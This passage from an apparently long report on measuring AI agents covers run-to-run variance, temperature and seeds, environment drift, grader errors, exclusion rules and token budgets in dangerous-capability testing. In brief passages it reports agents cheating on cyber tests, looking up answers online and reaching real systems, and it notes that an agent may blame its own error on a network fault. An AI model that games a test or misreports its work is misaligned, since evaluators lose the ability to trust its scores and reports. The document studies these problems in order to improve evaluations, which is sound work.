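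The researchers used three models with published weights. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a coding model with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which was used to train DeepSWE. They tested each pair at the temperature the model's developer recommends and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 configurations over 500 tasks produced 60,000 trajectories, with 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls.

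The gap between the lowest and highest scores in a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0 had the widest gap, with one run solving 60.6% of the tasks and another 66.6%. A developer who made one run before changing the agent and one after could therefore report a six-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

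The table gives the average of the ten runs and their standard deviation, which measures how far a typical run lies from the average.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
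| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any row. It appears to have increased the spread in four, although ten runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely enough to be sure of any one increase. Temperature 0 can fail to reduce the spread because the spread of the suite's score depends on how many tasks the agent solves only some of the time, and a very small amount of randomness is enough to produce it. If an agent has a 40% chance of solving a task, the result is a matter of luck whether the attempts diverge at the fifth token or the fiftieth.

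DeepSWE with R2E-Gym had many such tasks. At the recommended temperature, its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 52.9% and its pass^5 15.5%. The gap of 37.4 percentage points between pass@5 and pass^5 is the average chance that five attempts at a task include both a success and a failure. The agent also almost always or almost never solved many of the tasks, since pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5% if its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task.

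Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token to find where they first differed. With DeepSWE and nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). For Qwen3-32B, it came at token 9 at the recommended temperature and at token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding thus delayed the first difference by a few dozen tokens in trajectories that usually ran to thousands. The first difference came within roughly the first 1% of the trajectory.

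In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the part of Django, a web framework, that divides long lists into pages. Two attempts at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. The first then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the agent correctly guessed the file's location and searched only there, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

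Bjarnason and colleagues present the case as a small difference that grew into opposite outcomes. The order of events fits that account, but one pair of runs cannot show that the choice of phrase decided the result, because the two agents made many later choices that might also have mattered. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each phrase and compare the success rates.

The study is also limited to three models with published weights, code-repair tasks, and scaffolds that kept the entire conversation without summarising it. Long cyber attempts often need summaries, which can themselves differ between runs. The researchers expect longer tasks to show more variation, but they did not test this. Longer attempts offer more chances to diverge but also more chances to recover from a mistake. The design also can't separate variation caused by the server from variation caused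 by the tools, and Devstral-2 ran on the servers of its developer, Mistral, where the researchers could not see what else changed.

Setting the temperature to 0 also fails to narrow the spread of scores on other kinds of task. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each of its configurations 30 times on six sets of problems, including mathematics, programming and general questions. For some of these, it compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The spread of scores at 0 was about as wide as at 0.7, and in several cases wider. Most of the problems were much shorter than agentic tasks, so the length of agentic trajectories cannot be the only cause of variation at temperature 0. However, some of the methods tested make random choices of their own, which the temperature setting does not control.

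### Temperature also changes the ability being tested

Running a model at temperature 0 can substantially lower its success rate, which is a strong argument against treating that setting as neutral. DeepSWE's success rate with nano-agent fell from 31.4% at the recommended temperature of 1.0 to 20.4% at temperature 0, and with R2E-Gym it fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. These drops are far larger than the variation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Devstral-2, whose recommended temperature is only 0.2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0.

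In a dangerous-capability test, an error of this size could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. An attacker can use any temperature the provider allows, or any temperature at all if they have downloaded the weights. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 to get more consistent results may therefore measure a weaker agent than an attacker would use. The developer's recommended temperature is a better starting point, and the evaluator can try others on practice tasks before the test.

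### Why a fixed seed is not the answer

With a fixed seed and a repeatable server, the evaluator can keep the recommended temperature and still get the same text every time. But the evaluator can't tell from one repeated draw how typical it is. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task. If the environment is repeatable too, the agent will either succeed every time under a given seed or fail every time, and there is a 70% chance that it will fail. If it does, a thousand repetitions would produce a thousand failures, and an evaluator who counted them as separate attempts would conclude that the agent is harmless.

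Using a whole suite makes this less extreme but does not remove it. The ten runs of DeepSWE with R2E-Gym at the recommended temperature scored between 31.6% and 37.0%. A fixed seed would have given the same score every time, probably within that range, and evaluators could not have told whether it was high or low.

A fixed seed also doesn't control for chance when something else changes. If the evaluator rewords the instruction or the scaffold inserts today's date, the logits change, and the same seed can lead to a different trajectory. Comparing two scaffolds under one seed therefore still compares a single random draw from each. An evaluator who prefers a particular result could also search for a seed that produces it. If an agent solves a task half the time, trying five seeds has a 97% chance of producing at least one failure.

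Seeds are useful if each attempt has its own and the evaluator lists them all before the test. The attempts vary as they should, and a reviewer with the same set-up can replay any of them, for example to check a suspicious success. This is often impossible with commercial models. Potatmitis and colleagues note that most providers' interfaces either offer no control over the seed or stop giving repeatable results when the provider changes its infrastructure.

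### Changes that the evaluator cannot see

An evaluator who makes several attempts can see how much they vary, but a change in the served model can shift all of them together, which repetition may not reveal. The main guidance on such changes comes from *Best Practice*, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, developed it for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* formally leaves agentic tests to other documents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

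Providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to this guidance. One provider may set a lower limit on input length than another, which matters for an agent whose conversation keeps growing. Another may use *quantisation*, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computing, but makes its calculations less precise and may weaken its abilities. Faults in the serving program can also degrade a model, as can errors in the chat template, the format that marks which text comes from the user and which from a tool. Evaluators who run a model themselves are particularly at risk of such errors, because nobody else may have checked their set-up.

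These problems are hard to detect from a total score. If a provider's update lowered DeepSWE's true success rate by three percentage points, one run before the update and one after it would not reveal the loss, because single runs already differed by up to 5.4 points with no known change. The guidance recommends checking early results from a small exploratory set against published scores and investigating any substantial discrepancy. It suggests two to five items for that set, which is enough to expose a broken chat template but little else. A model whose true success rate on such items had fallen from 80% to 60% would still solve at least four out of five about a third of the time.

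A secret suite of dangerous tasks may have no published scores, so an evaluator can instead keep a larger set of harmless reference tasks and run it at the beginning and end of each testing period. When comparing two models, alternating their attempts over the same days also helps. If one model runs in March and the other in April, a change at the provider can look like a difference between the models.

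How much an evaluator can hold constant depends mainly on who runs the model.

| Condition | Published weights on the evaluator's servers | Closed model through a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep the files and check that they are unchanged | Log the exact version name and the dates of use |
| Quantisation | Choose and fix it | Ask the provider and log the answer |
| Serving program and chat template | Fix the version and keep a copy | Log any notice of a change |
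| GPUs | Fix the type and number | Usually unknown |
| Batch effects | Use batch-invariant kernels or one request at a time | Log the time of each attempt |
| Temperature, top-k and top-p | Set and record them | Set them if possible, otherwise log that the provider controls them |
| Seeds | Assign one per attempt | Log them if available, without assuming that they work |

With everything in the middle column fixed, a reviewer can check a transcript by running the model again on the same input and testing whether the tokens or logits are exactly equal. *DiFR* describes this procedure. For a closed model, a version name is weaker evidence, because it identifies what the provider says it served and may not record a change in quantisation or software. The same name can also refer to different weights. The two checkpoints that AISI tested in April and May 2026 were both versions of Claude Mythos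 Preview.

Logs are especially important after a provider retires a closed model, because outsiders can no longer run it. They can reanalyse the first evaluator's transcripts but cannot test whether a different temperature or a larger budget would have changed the result. The international guidance asks evaluators to keep full records of inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. If a safety decision depends on the result, the evaluator can also ask the developer to preserve the tested checkpoint and provide access to it for later checks. A model with published weights can still be run as long as someone keeps the files and the old serving software still works.

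## Changes and faults in the tools, environment and grader

An agent's score also depends on its tools, environment and grader. The same model with the same instructions can fail because a package was updated, a virtual machine ran out of memory or the grader rejected a correct answer. Many such faults affect every attempt at a task alike, so repeating the attempt does not reveal them.

The best measurements come from coding agents, mostly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public suite of 89 tasks that an agent solves through a command line. Its makers checked the tasks with human review, automated review and deliberate attempts to cheat before releasing them. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still found defects in 28 of the 89. It compared the scores of 19 agents on the original suite and on a repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage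 points and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, although the overall order hardly changed.

### Container images and package versions

Evaluators usually store a task's operating system, software and files in a *container image*, from which they can start any number of identical copies. But if the script that builds the image installs the newest version of a package, an image built in June may differ from one built in March. Some tasks also download packages or call public services while the agent works. Buchanan and colleagues found *environment drift*, meaning changes like these after a task's release, in 12 of the 28 defective tasks.

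Drift can make a task harder or easier. If a target's web server updates itself to a version without the vulnerability, the agent can no longer break in, while a better release of a security tool may complete much of the task for the agent. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by the coding-software company Cursor, Jain describes a task based on an old bug in the program jq. The image contained a later copy of jq without the bug. The agent could not reproduce the problem, concluded that a fix already existed and searched for it.

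A label such as "latest" can point to different images on different days, so evaluators should pin an image by its *digest*, a code calculated from its exact contents. They can check for drift by running each task's reference solution, a sequence of steps known to work, before every testing period. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check because the inexpensive language models they asked to classify defects often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. The check misses changes that leave the reference solution working but block or open other routes to a solution. Some cyber ranges also have no reference solution. AISI's designers planted no route through Zero Energy, so they had nothing to rerun until a model solved it.

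### CPU, memory and time limits

The software that runs a container takes two memory settings, a guaranteed amount and a limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company's engineers set both to the figure that Terminal-Bench recommends, a momentary spike in memory use could kill a container, and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. The official leaderboard used a more lenient system, so Anthropic's scores did not match the scores there.

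The engineers then ran the suite with the same Claude model and scaffold under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. Tripling the limit cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed by no more than chance would explain. Most of the killed attempts would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors only a little further, to 0.5%, yet the success rate rose by almost four more percentage points, to six above the strict setting. The extra memory allowed approaches that the limit had ruled out. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages, which can use up the memory before they write the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

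The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than three points until they know that the set-ups matched. It also recommends a kill limit high enough to absorb spikes in memory use but low enough that scores stay within noise of those at the guaranteed amount of memory. That rule works well for comparing models, but in a danger assessment the most generous setting is the relevant one unless the threat model restricts hardware, because an attacker can usually rent a larger machine.

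Time limits can have larger effects. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout, ranging from 18% to 68% depending on the scaffold. At the standard limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the company's Codex scaffold than with the simpler Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limit to as much as 32 times the original, so much of it was due to speed rather than ability. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

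A time limit also makes the score depend on how busy the model's provider is. An agent gets 180 steps in an hour if each step takes 20 seconds, but only 120 if a busy server slows each step to 30 seconds. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day and suspected this cause, but they did not measure it. A token limit avoids the problem. An evaluator who needs a time limit can stop the clock while the agent waits for the model.

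Buchanan and colleagues raise a limit when the reference solution and the grader barely fit within it, and generally allow at least 1.5 times what the solution and grader need. This is a minimum because an agent that has to explore may need far more time than a reference solution that goes straight to the answer.

### Network faults and leftover state

In a cyber test, an agent can easily mistake a network fault for a defence. A connection may time out because of a firewall or a crashed virtual machine, and the agent may give up a promising route after the timeout. To detect such faults, the evaluator can run a small program that contacts every target machine at regular intervals and keeps a log the agent can't access.

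*DuMateBench* (2026) deliberately creates such faults, including failed address look-ups, blocked ports, delays and lost data, to test whether agents recover. Each fault follows a schedule with a recorded random seed. The faults affect only the agent's own traffic, while messages to and from the model travel separately. Evaluators who are not testing resilience can still use the method to check that their logs record a fault they have caused.

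Accounts and files left over from one attempt can help or hinder the next, so *InfraBench* (2026), a suite about running computer infrastructure, creates a new environment for every attempt. Attempts can still affect each other if they share something outside the environment, such as a download cache or an internet address. Ten parallel attempts from one address may exceed a website's request limit when a single attempt would not. If the success rate rises or falls steadily with the order of the attempts, earlier attempts are probably affecting later ones.

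### What a broken task does to a score

Suppose 10% of a suite's tasks are impossible because of a defect. An agent that solves 60% of the working tasks will score 54%, and its pass@k cannot exceed 90% however large *k* is. In a dangerous-capability test, this error makes the model look safer than it is.

The most common defect in Terminal-Bench 2.0 was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, which Buchanan and colleagues found in 57% of the defective tasks. In one, the grader required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but the instructions omitted this requirement. After repairs mainly to the grader, success rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%. This increase alone adds about two points to the suite's average score. Other repairs lowered success rates by removing credit for wrong answers.

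The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) treats a failure shared by every agent as a warning sign. In one task, three agents all correctly named the faulty section of an electricity network, but the grader marked them wrong because of an error in its code. The reference solution had not exposed the error because it used the same faulty code as the grader.

This method works best when the agents are strong relative to the tasks. Dangerous-capability suites deliberately include tasks that no model has yet solved, and evaluators would expect every agent to fail these even if the tasks were sound. Someone has to solve such a task independently, or at least verify each step of a possible solution, before a score of zero on it counts as evidence of safety.

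Removing troublesome tasks also leaves the score on the full suite uncertain. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. If an agent solved 334 of the 477, its score would be 70.0%. Its score on the full suite could have been from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved.

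### Live web, recorded web or closed replica

An evaluator can give the agent the live internet, a recording of it or a closed replica.

| Environment | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Live web | The sites an attacker would use | Sites change, answers may appear and the agent can harm outsiders |
| Recorded web | The same saved pages in every attempt | The agent gets nothing if it asks for a page nobody saved |
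| Closed replica | Working copies of sites or networks that the evaluator can reset | The designers may leave out something that matters |

The best argument for giving agents live web access is that attackers have it. AISI allowed open internet access in some tests for this reason, according to its *Incident Report*. However, the web may contain the answers. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for successes that bypassed the skill under test. On Cybench, a suite of 40 tasks from security competitions, agents found the flag or a walkthrough online in 0.3% of logs. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a specified vulnerability, agents succeeded by some other means in 4.8% of logs. Both figures are lower bounds because the search can miss cases.

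Leaks can be much more common in suites built from old software bugs. Jain compared ordinary scores with scores after Cursor removed the software's change history and restricted internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Open access can therefore exaggerate progress. On a related suite, SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under ordinary conditions but by 6.0 under the restrictions.

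These figures come from a company that sells a coding agent, although the score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell more than either Claude model's on SWE-bench Pro. The restrictions may also have blocked legitimate uses of the web, so copied answers may not explain the whole drop. According to Jain, Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved on that benchmark, or about 55% of all its tasks. Yet its score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions, so it could apparently have solved many of those tasks without looking anything up. An evaluator who finds a copied answer should therefore repeat the task with access to the answer blocked before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

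Whether looking something up counts as cheating depends on the threat model. An agent that finds a walkthrough for a competition task has avoided the problem, since real attackers have no walkthrough for breaking into a particular company's network. They can, however, use published attack code for known vulnerabilities. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes new instructions for CVE-Bench that let agents download the target's source code but not look up attack code. These instructions suit a test of whether the model can develop an attack itself. An assessor who wants to know what an attacker could achieve with the model might allow agents to look up attack code too.

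Closed replicas have also had problems. WebArena, a suite from 2023, uses self-hosted copies of sites such as a shop and a discussion forum. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues found that a leading agent on the suite contained rules written specifically for WebArena's tasks, such as a fixed pattern for the address of a user's profile page. Such a rule works on a fixed copy but can fail when a real site changes its addresses. Replicas can also leak answers. CAISI found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that the agents could read.

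CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. In cyber tests it allows agents to install packages and visit a list of approved sites, because installing software was the most common use of the internet in its logs. This keeps the tests mostly realistic, but the packages can still change, so the evaluator should keep local copies. Incidents in 2026 in which agents under test reached real systems have strengthened the case for closed environments. If a test needs the live web, saving every page the agent receives lets a reviewer check later whether any contained the answer.

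### Graders that vary

In a capture-the-flag task, the grader only has to compare two strings. Grading other tasks requires judgement, such as deciding whether a laboratory procedure would work, and evaluators often use a language model, called an *autograder*, to do it. An autograder's verdict on the same answer can vary between runs, for the same reasons that an agent's output does. Ordinary grading programs can vary too. When Buchanan and colleagues applied their method to tasks from other suites, human reviewers found one grader that gave inconsistent results and another that ran the agent's program twice.

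*ProbeAgent* (2026) regraded reference solutions 225 times across 72 environments and found no variation in the scores. This is weak evidence that grading is consistent, because reference solutions are clearly correct and scores are most likely to vary on borderline answers. A better check is to grade a sample of real attempts several times, including some that barely passed or failed.

Consistent errors can do more damage. If the true success rate is *p*, the grader passes a share *a* of failures and it rejects a share *b* of successes, the expected score is

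*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose the grader marks 5% of failed runs as successes (*a*) and 10% of successful runs as failures (*b*). A true success rate of 30% then gives a score of 30.5%, because the errors nearly cancel. A true rate of 2% gives 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When successes are rare, a person should therefore check every run graded as a success.

AISI's *LLM judges on trial* notes that autograders tend to favour long answers and answers from models of their own family. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a way to measure such biases while estimating the result that the evaluator wants. They use a generalised linear model, which predicts each grade from a weighted sum of factors. For pass-or-fail grades, a simple version is

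log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = β₀ + β₁ × (autograder rather than human) + β₂ × (agent and grader from the same family).

Here *P* is the chance of a pass, and each bracket is 1 if the description in it applies and 0 otherwise. If β₂ were 0.4, an answer with a 30% chance of passing would have a 39% chance when the grader came from the agent's own family. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each weight, which shows when there are too few grades to estimate it well. To estimate β₁, the evaluator needs human grades as well as automatic ones. If the humans make the same mistakes as the autograder, the statistical model cannot detect them.

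### Reading the transcripts

A score of zero does not show whether the agent tried. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 transcripts, reports that one model refused the task in 30% of its attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether this model was able to solve the tasks it had refused.

The length of the transcripts had revealed the problem. About 30% of that model's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, nearly all of them variants of the same apology, which the model typically entered into the tool for submitting flags. It called this tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI also found that three other models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a call in every message. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though AISI had set it to "high". The software could read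 nearly all commands, so the tools themselves were working. Different prompts might have improved the results, as AISI suggests for the low rates of tool use.

Thousands of long transcripts are too many to read in full, so Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading a sample that includes attempts that hit a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, tasks with mixed results and agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. A keyword search can find standard error messages in the rest. It works less well for refusals because models word them in many ways, but a language model can scan for those. People then need to check a sample of the transcripts it flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

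| Part | Sign of a fault | What to pin, record or reset |
|---|---|---|
| Image and packages | "Command not found" or "module not found" | Pin the image digest and package versions |
| CPU and memory | A process dies or an installation breaks off | Record both memory settings, the number of CPUs and peak use |
| Time limit | The attempt ends in the middle of a command | Record the limit and time spent waiting for the model |
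| Network | Connection timeouts or long gaps before output | Log delays and the state of each target machine |
| Leftover state | Files or accounts that the agent did not create | Restore a clean copy before each attempt |
| Websites | Missing pages, or a page with the solution | Save the pages and record the approved sites |
| Grader | A valid answer fails, or an empty one passes | Pin the version and save the final state for regrading |

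Transcript review also has to catch successes achieved by breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that every model in an AISI study tried to cheat on its cyber tests, in 7.8% to 14.1% of attempts.

### Which attempts to discard or repeat

Some attempts fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a suite about making programs faster, lists 768 scored attempts by eight agents and another 349 that went unscored because of interruptions or faults. In 215 of those 349, the connection to the model failed. With so many exclusions, a careless rule for deciding which attempts to exclude could badly distort the results.

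Suppose an agent's true success rate is 30%, and the evaluator wrongly blames a fifth of its failures on the equipment. Out of 100 attempts, 30 succeed and 70 fail, but the evaluator throws out 14 of the failures. The score becomes 30 out of 86, or about 35%. Repeating the 14 attempts does not correct it if the evaluator judges the repeats in the same way. In general, if the evaluator discards a share *f* of genuine failures, the expected score is

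*p* / (1 − *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *f* were one half, the same agent would score 46%. Evaluators can inflate a score this way without intending to mislead, because people look for technical excuses after a failure and rarely after a success. The opposite mistake is to count every attempt ruined by a real equipment fault as a failure, which lowers the score. If such faults ruin 10% of attempts at random, a true score of 30% becomes 27%.

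The evaluator should therefore write the rule before the first attempt. The version below builds on *InfraBench*, which repeats attempts that fail during set-up but scores everything that happens after the agent starts.

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The environment fails before the agent starts | Repeat without a score |
| A provider outage or machine crash that the agent did not cause | Resume from a saved state, or repeat if that is impossible |
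| The grader crashes | Run it again on the saved final state |
| The agent exceeds a limit or breaks its own environment | Score as a failure |
| The agent refuses, or a provider's filter stops it | Score as a failure and report the share separately |
| The agent succeeds by breaking the rules | Score as a failure, close the loophole and test again |
| The task is defective | Repair it and repeat all attempts by all agents, or remove it for everyone |

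*InfraBench* counts a run as a failure if the agent damages its environment so badly that the grader cannot run, since agents could otherwise get another attempt by breaking the environment. *Accelerate Bench* and *Group of Skills* (2026) also count an agent's timeouts as failures, and *Accelerate Bench* does the same when an agent runs out of memory. Failing an agent for running out of memory is fair only if the limit leaves room for brief spikes, as Anthropic's experiment showed.

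Reviewers who decide whether an attempt was faulty should not know its score, and they should use the same criteria for successful and failed attempts. They should base the decision on logs from the test infrastructure, since an agent may report its own mistake as a network fault. Evaluators need to be equally careful in how they treat cheating, as METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

Even a correct rule for handling faults can bias the score if faults interrupt long attempts more often. Suppose the equipment has a 2% chance of failing in any hour, successes take 5 hours and failures take 15. About 90% of the successes will finish without a fault, but only 74% of the failures will. If the evaluator discards and repeats every interrupted attempt, an agent with a true success rate of 30% will score about 34%. Saving the state of the environment and the conversation at intervals avoids this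 bias, because the agent can resume from the last save.

The evaluator should also publish the number of discarded attempts and the reason for each. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned attempts in its additional experiments received a score, and in one comparison it counts every unscored attempt as a failure. For a danger assessment, counting them all as successes is also useful. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed attempts and lost one to an infrastructure fault, so its success rate over the 12 planned attempts is between 92% and 100%. If it had lost six of the 12 and solved the rest, the range would have been 50% to 100%, and the reason for the losses would have mattered far more.

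## Effects of the scaffold, the prompt and the token budget

Attempts in an evaluation normally share the same scaffold, instructions and token budget, so repeating them shows how much the score varies under that setup but not what it would be under another. The difference between setups can be far larger than the spread between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiments, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent but 34.9% with R2E-Gym. An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym could have got about 35% every time they repeated the suite. The better scaffold also depended on the model, since Qwen3-32B did better with R2E-Gym.

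Adjusting these choices to bring out what a model can do is called *elicitation*. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, it can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. AISI pointed out in its review of transcripts that a success rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks.

### What the scaffold decides

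The tools determine what the agent can do and see. If a scanning tool passes on only the first 200 lines of its output, the agent won't see a vulnerable machine listed on line 350. An agent without a browser may have to write its own program to log in to a web page, which uses tokens and adds a chance of error.

The scaffold also determines what information the agent retains. In *context compaction*, the scaffold replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. If the summary omits a password that the agent found earlier, the agent has to find it again.

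Retry rules can change the score too. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in one attempt on five suites outside cybersecurity. In half of the attempts, the agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved, and in the other half it also learned whether the answer was right. Extra submissions raised the success rate on every suite. The gain was 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without.

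Feedback of this kind is realistic in a network attack but less so for an untested laboratory procedure. The scoring rule also affects the measured success rate. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, even if the agent later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most suites. This stricter rule is closer to the situation of an attacker who can't check the answers and so wouldn't know which one to use.

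Finally, the scaffold determines when an attempt ends. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when another language model judged at least three answers in a row to be equivalent. On SWE-bench Pro, a suite of software repairs, this rule ended 31.0% of the attempts with feedback, while the token limit ended only 0.3%. Nearly doubling the usual token limit raised the average score there by 0.3 points, but a larger budget could not have helped the attempts that the rule had already stopped. The small gain may therefore reflect the stopping rule as much as the models.

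### How much a larger budget helps

A long attempt uses up its token budget quickly because the model rereads the conversation before each command. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-bench Pro can take 16 million tokens, an average of 64,000 per turn. At that rate, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allowed per task in some earlier cyber tests would run out after 39 turns.

For AISI's 2026 study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4). All six used the same scaffold and made five attempts at each task with feedback and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget above the usual limit in published tests. Where that limit varies, the gain is measured from the highest one.

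| Suite | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The estimated gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the models differed widely. On HealthBench, a token budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The agents had no tools on HealthBench.

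The measured gain from a larger budget also depends on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software suites by about 25%. The table's 1.3 points for Terminal-Bench cover only the increase from 7.3 to 10 million tokens. Most of the improvement came at smaller budgets, so an evaluator who read only the table could wrongly conclude that budgets hardly matter for software tasks.

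Larger budgets also let models solve more tasks in cyber tests. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular each ran some of their private tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so many attackers could afford it.

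No model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed 10 million would probably have seen Claude Mythos Preview fail however many attempts it made, even though it finished 3 of 10 with 100 million. AISI found that the tokens needed to solve a task rise with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these may matter most in a dangerous-capability suite.

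### Why a curve says more than one score

Let *S*(*t*) be the share of attempts that succeed within *t* tokens. To draw this curve, an evaluator can run every attempt with the largest budget and record the token count at each success. Suppose four of ten attempts succeed, after 4, 9, 22 and 41 million tokens. *S*(*t*) is then 10% at 5 million tokens, 20% at 10 million, 30% at 25 million and 40% at 50 million. If the agent knows its budget, the low end of the curve only approximates the scores it would get with smaller budgets, because it might plan differently with fewer tokens.

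A test limited to 5 million tokens could give two models the same 10% score even if only one of them would improve by 50 million. For tasks that no model has finished, evaluators can plot partial progress instead, as AISI does with the average number of steps completed on "The Last Ones".

The slope at the end of the curve shows whether the test stopped too early. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, 100 million tokens might bring the score to about 35%. The pattern can't continue forever, and AISI says its samples are too small to estimate success rates precisely. Even so, an evaluator who sees this slope should not report 30% as the model's limit.

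McFadyen and colleagues turn this into a rule. If *B* is the largest budget tested, they calculate

*g* = (*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain over the last doubling, expressed in percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat the curve as nearly flat if *g* is below 1. By this rule, all ten models tested on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of five on "The Last Ones" at 100 million. The rule is easily triggered, since two late successes among the 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks are enough. In a danger assessment that is a tolerable fault, because a false alarm leads only to a longer test.

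Irregular proposes another guide, the *cost per success*: the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the budget at which it is lowest, to avoid overspending. Suppose 100 attempts with a small budget cost $200 and produce 4 successes, while 100 with a large budget cost $900 and produce 12. The cost per success is $50 with the small budget and $75 with the large one. An attacker who would accept any victim might choose the small budget, but one targeting a particular network may need the large one. The budget with the lowest cost per success is therefore too small for testing what a determined attacker could do.

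### Newer models gain more

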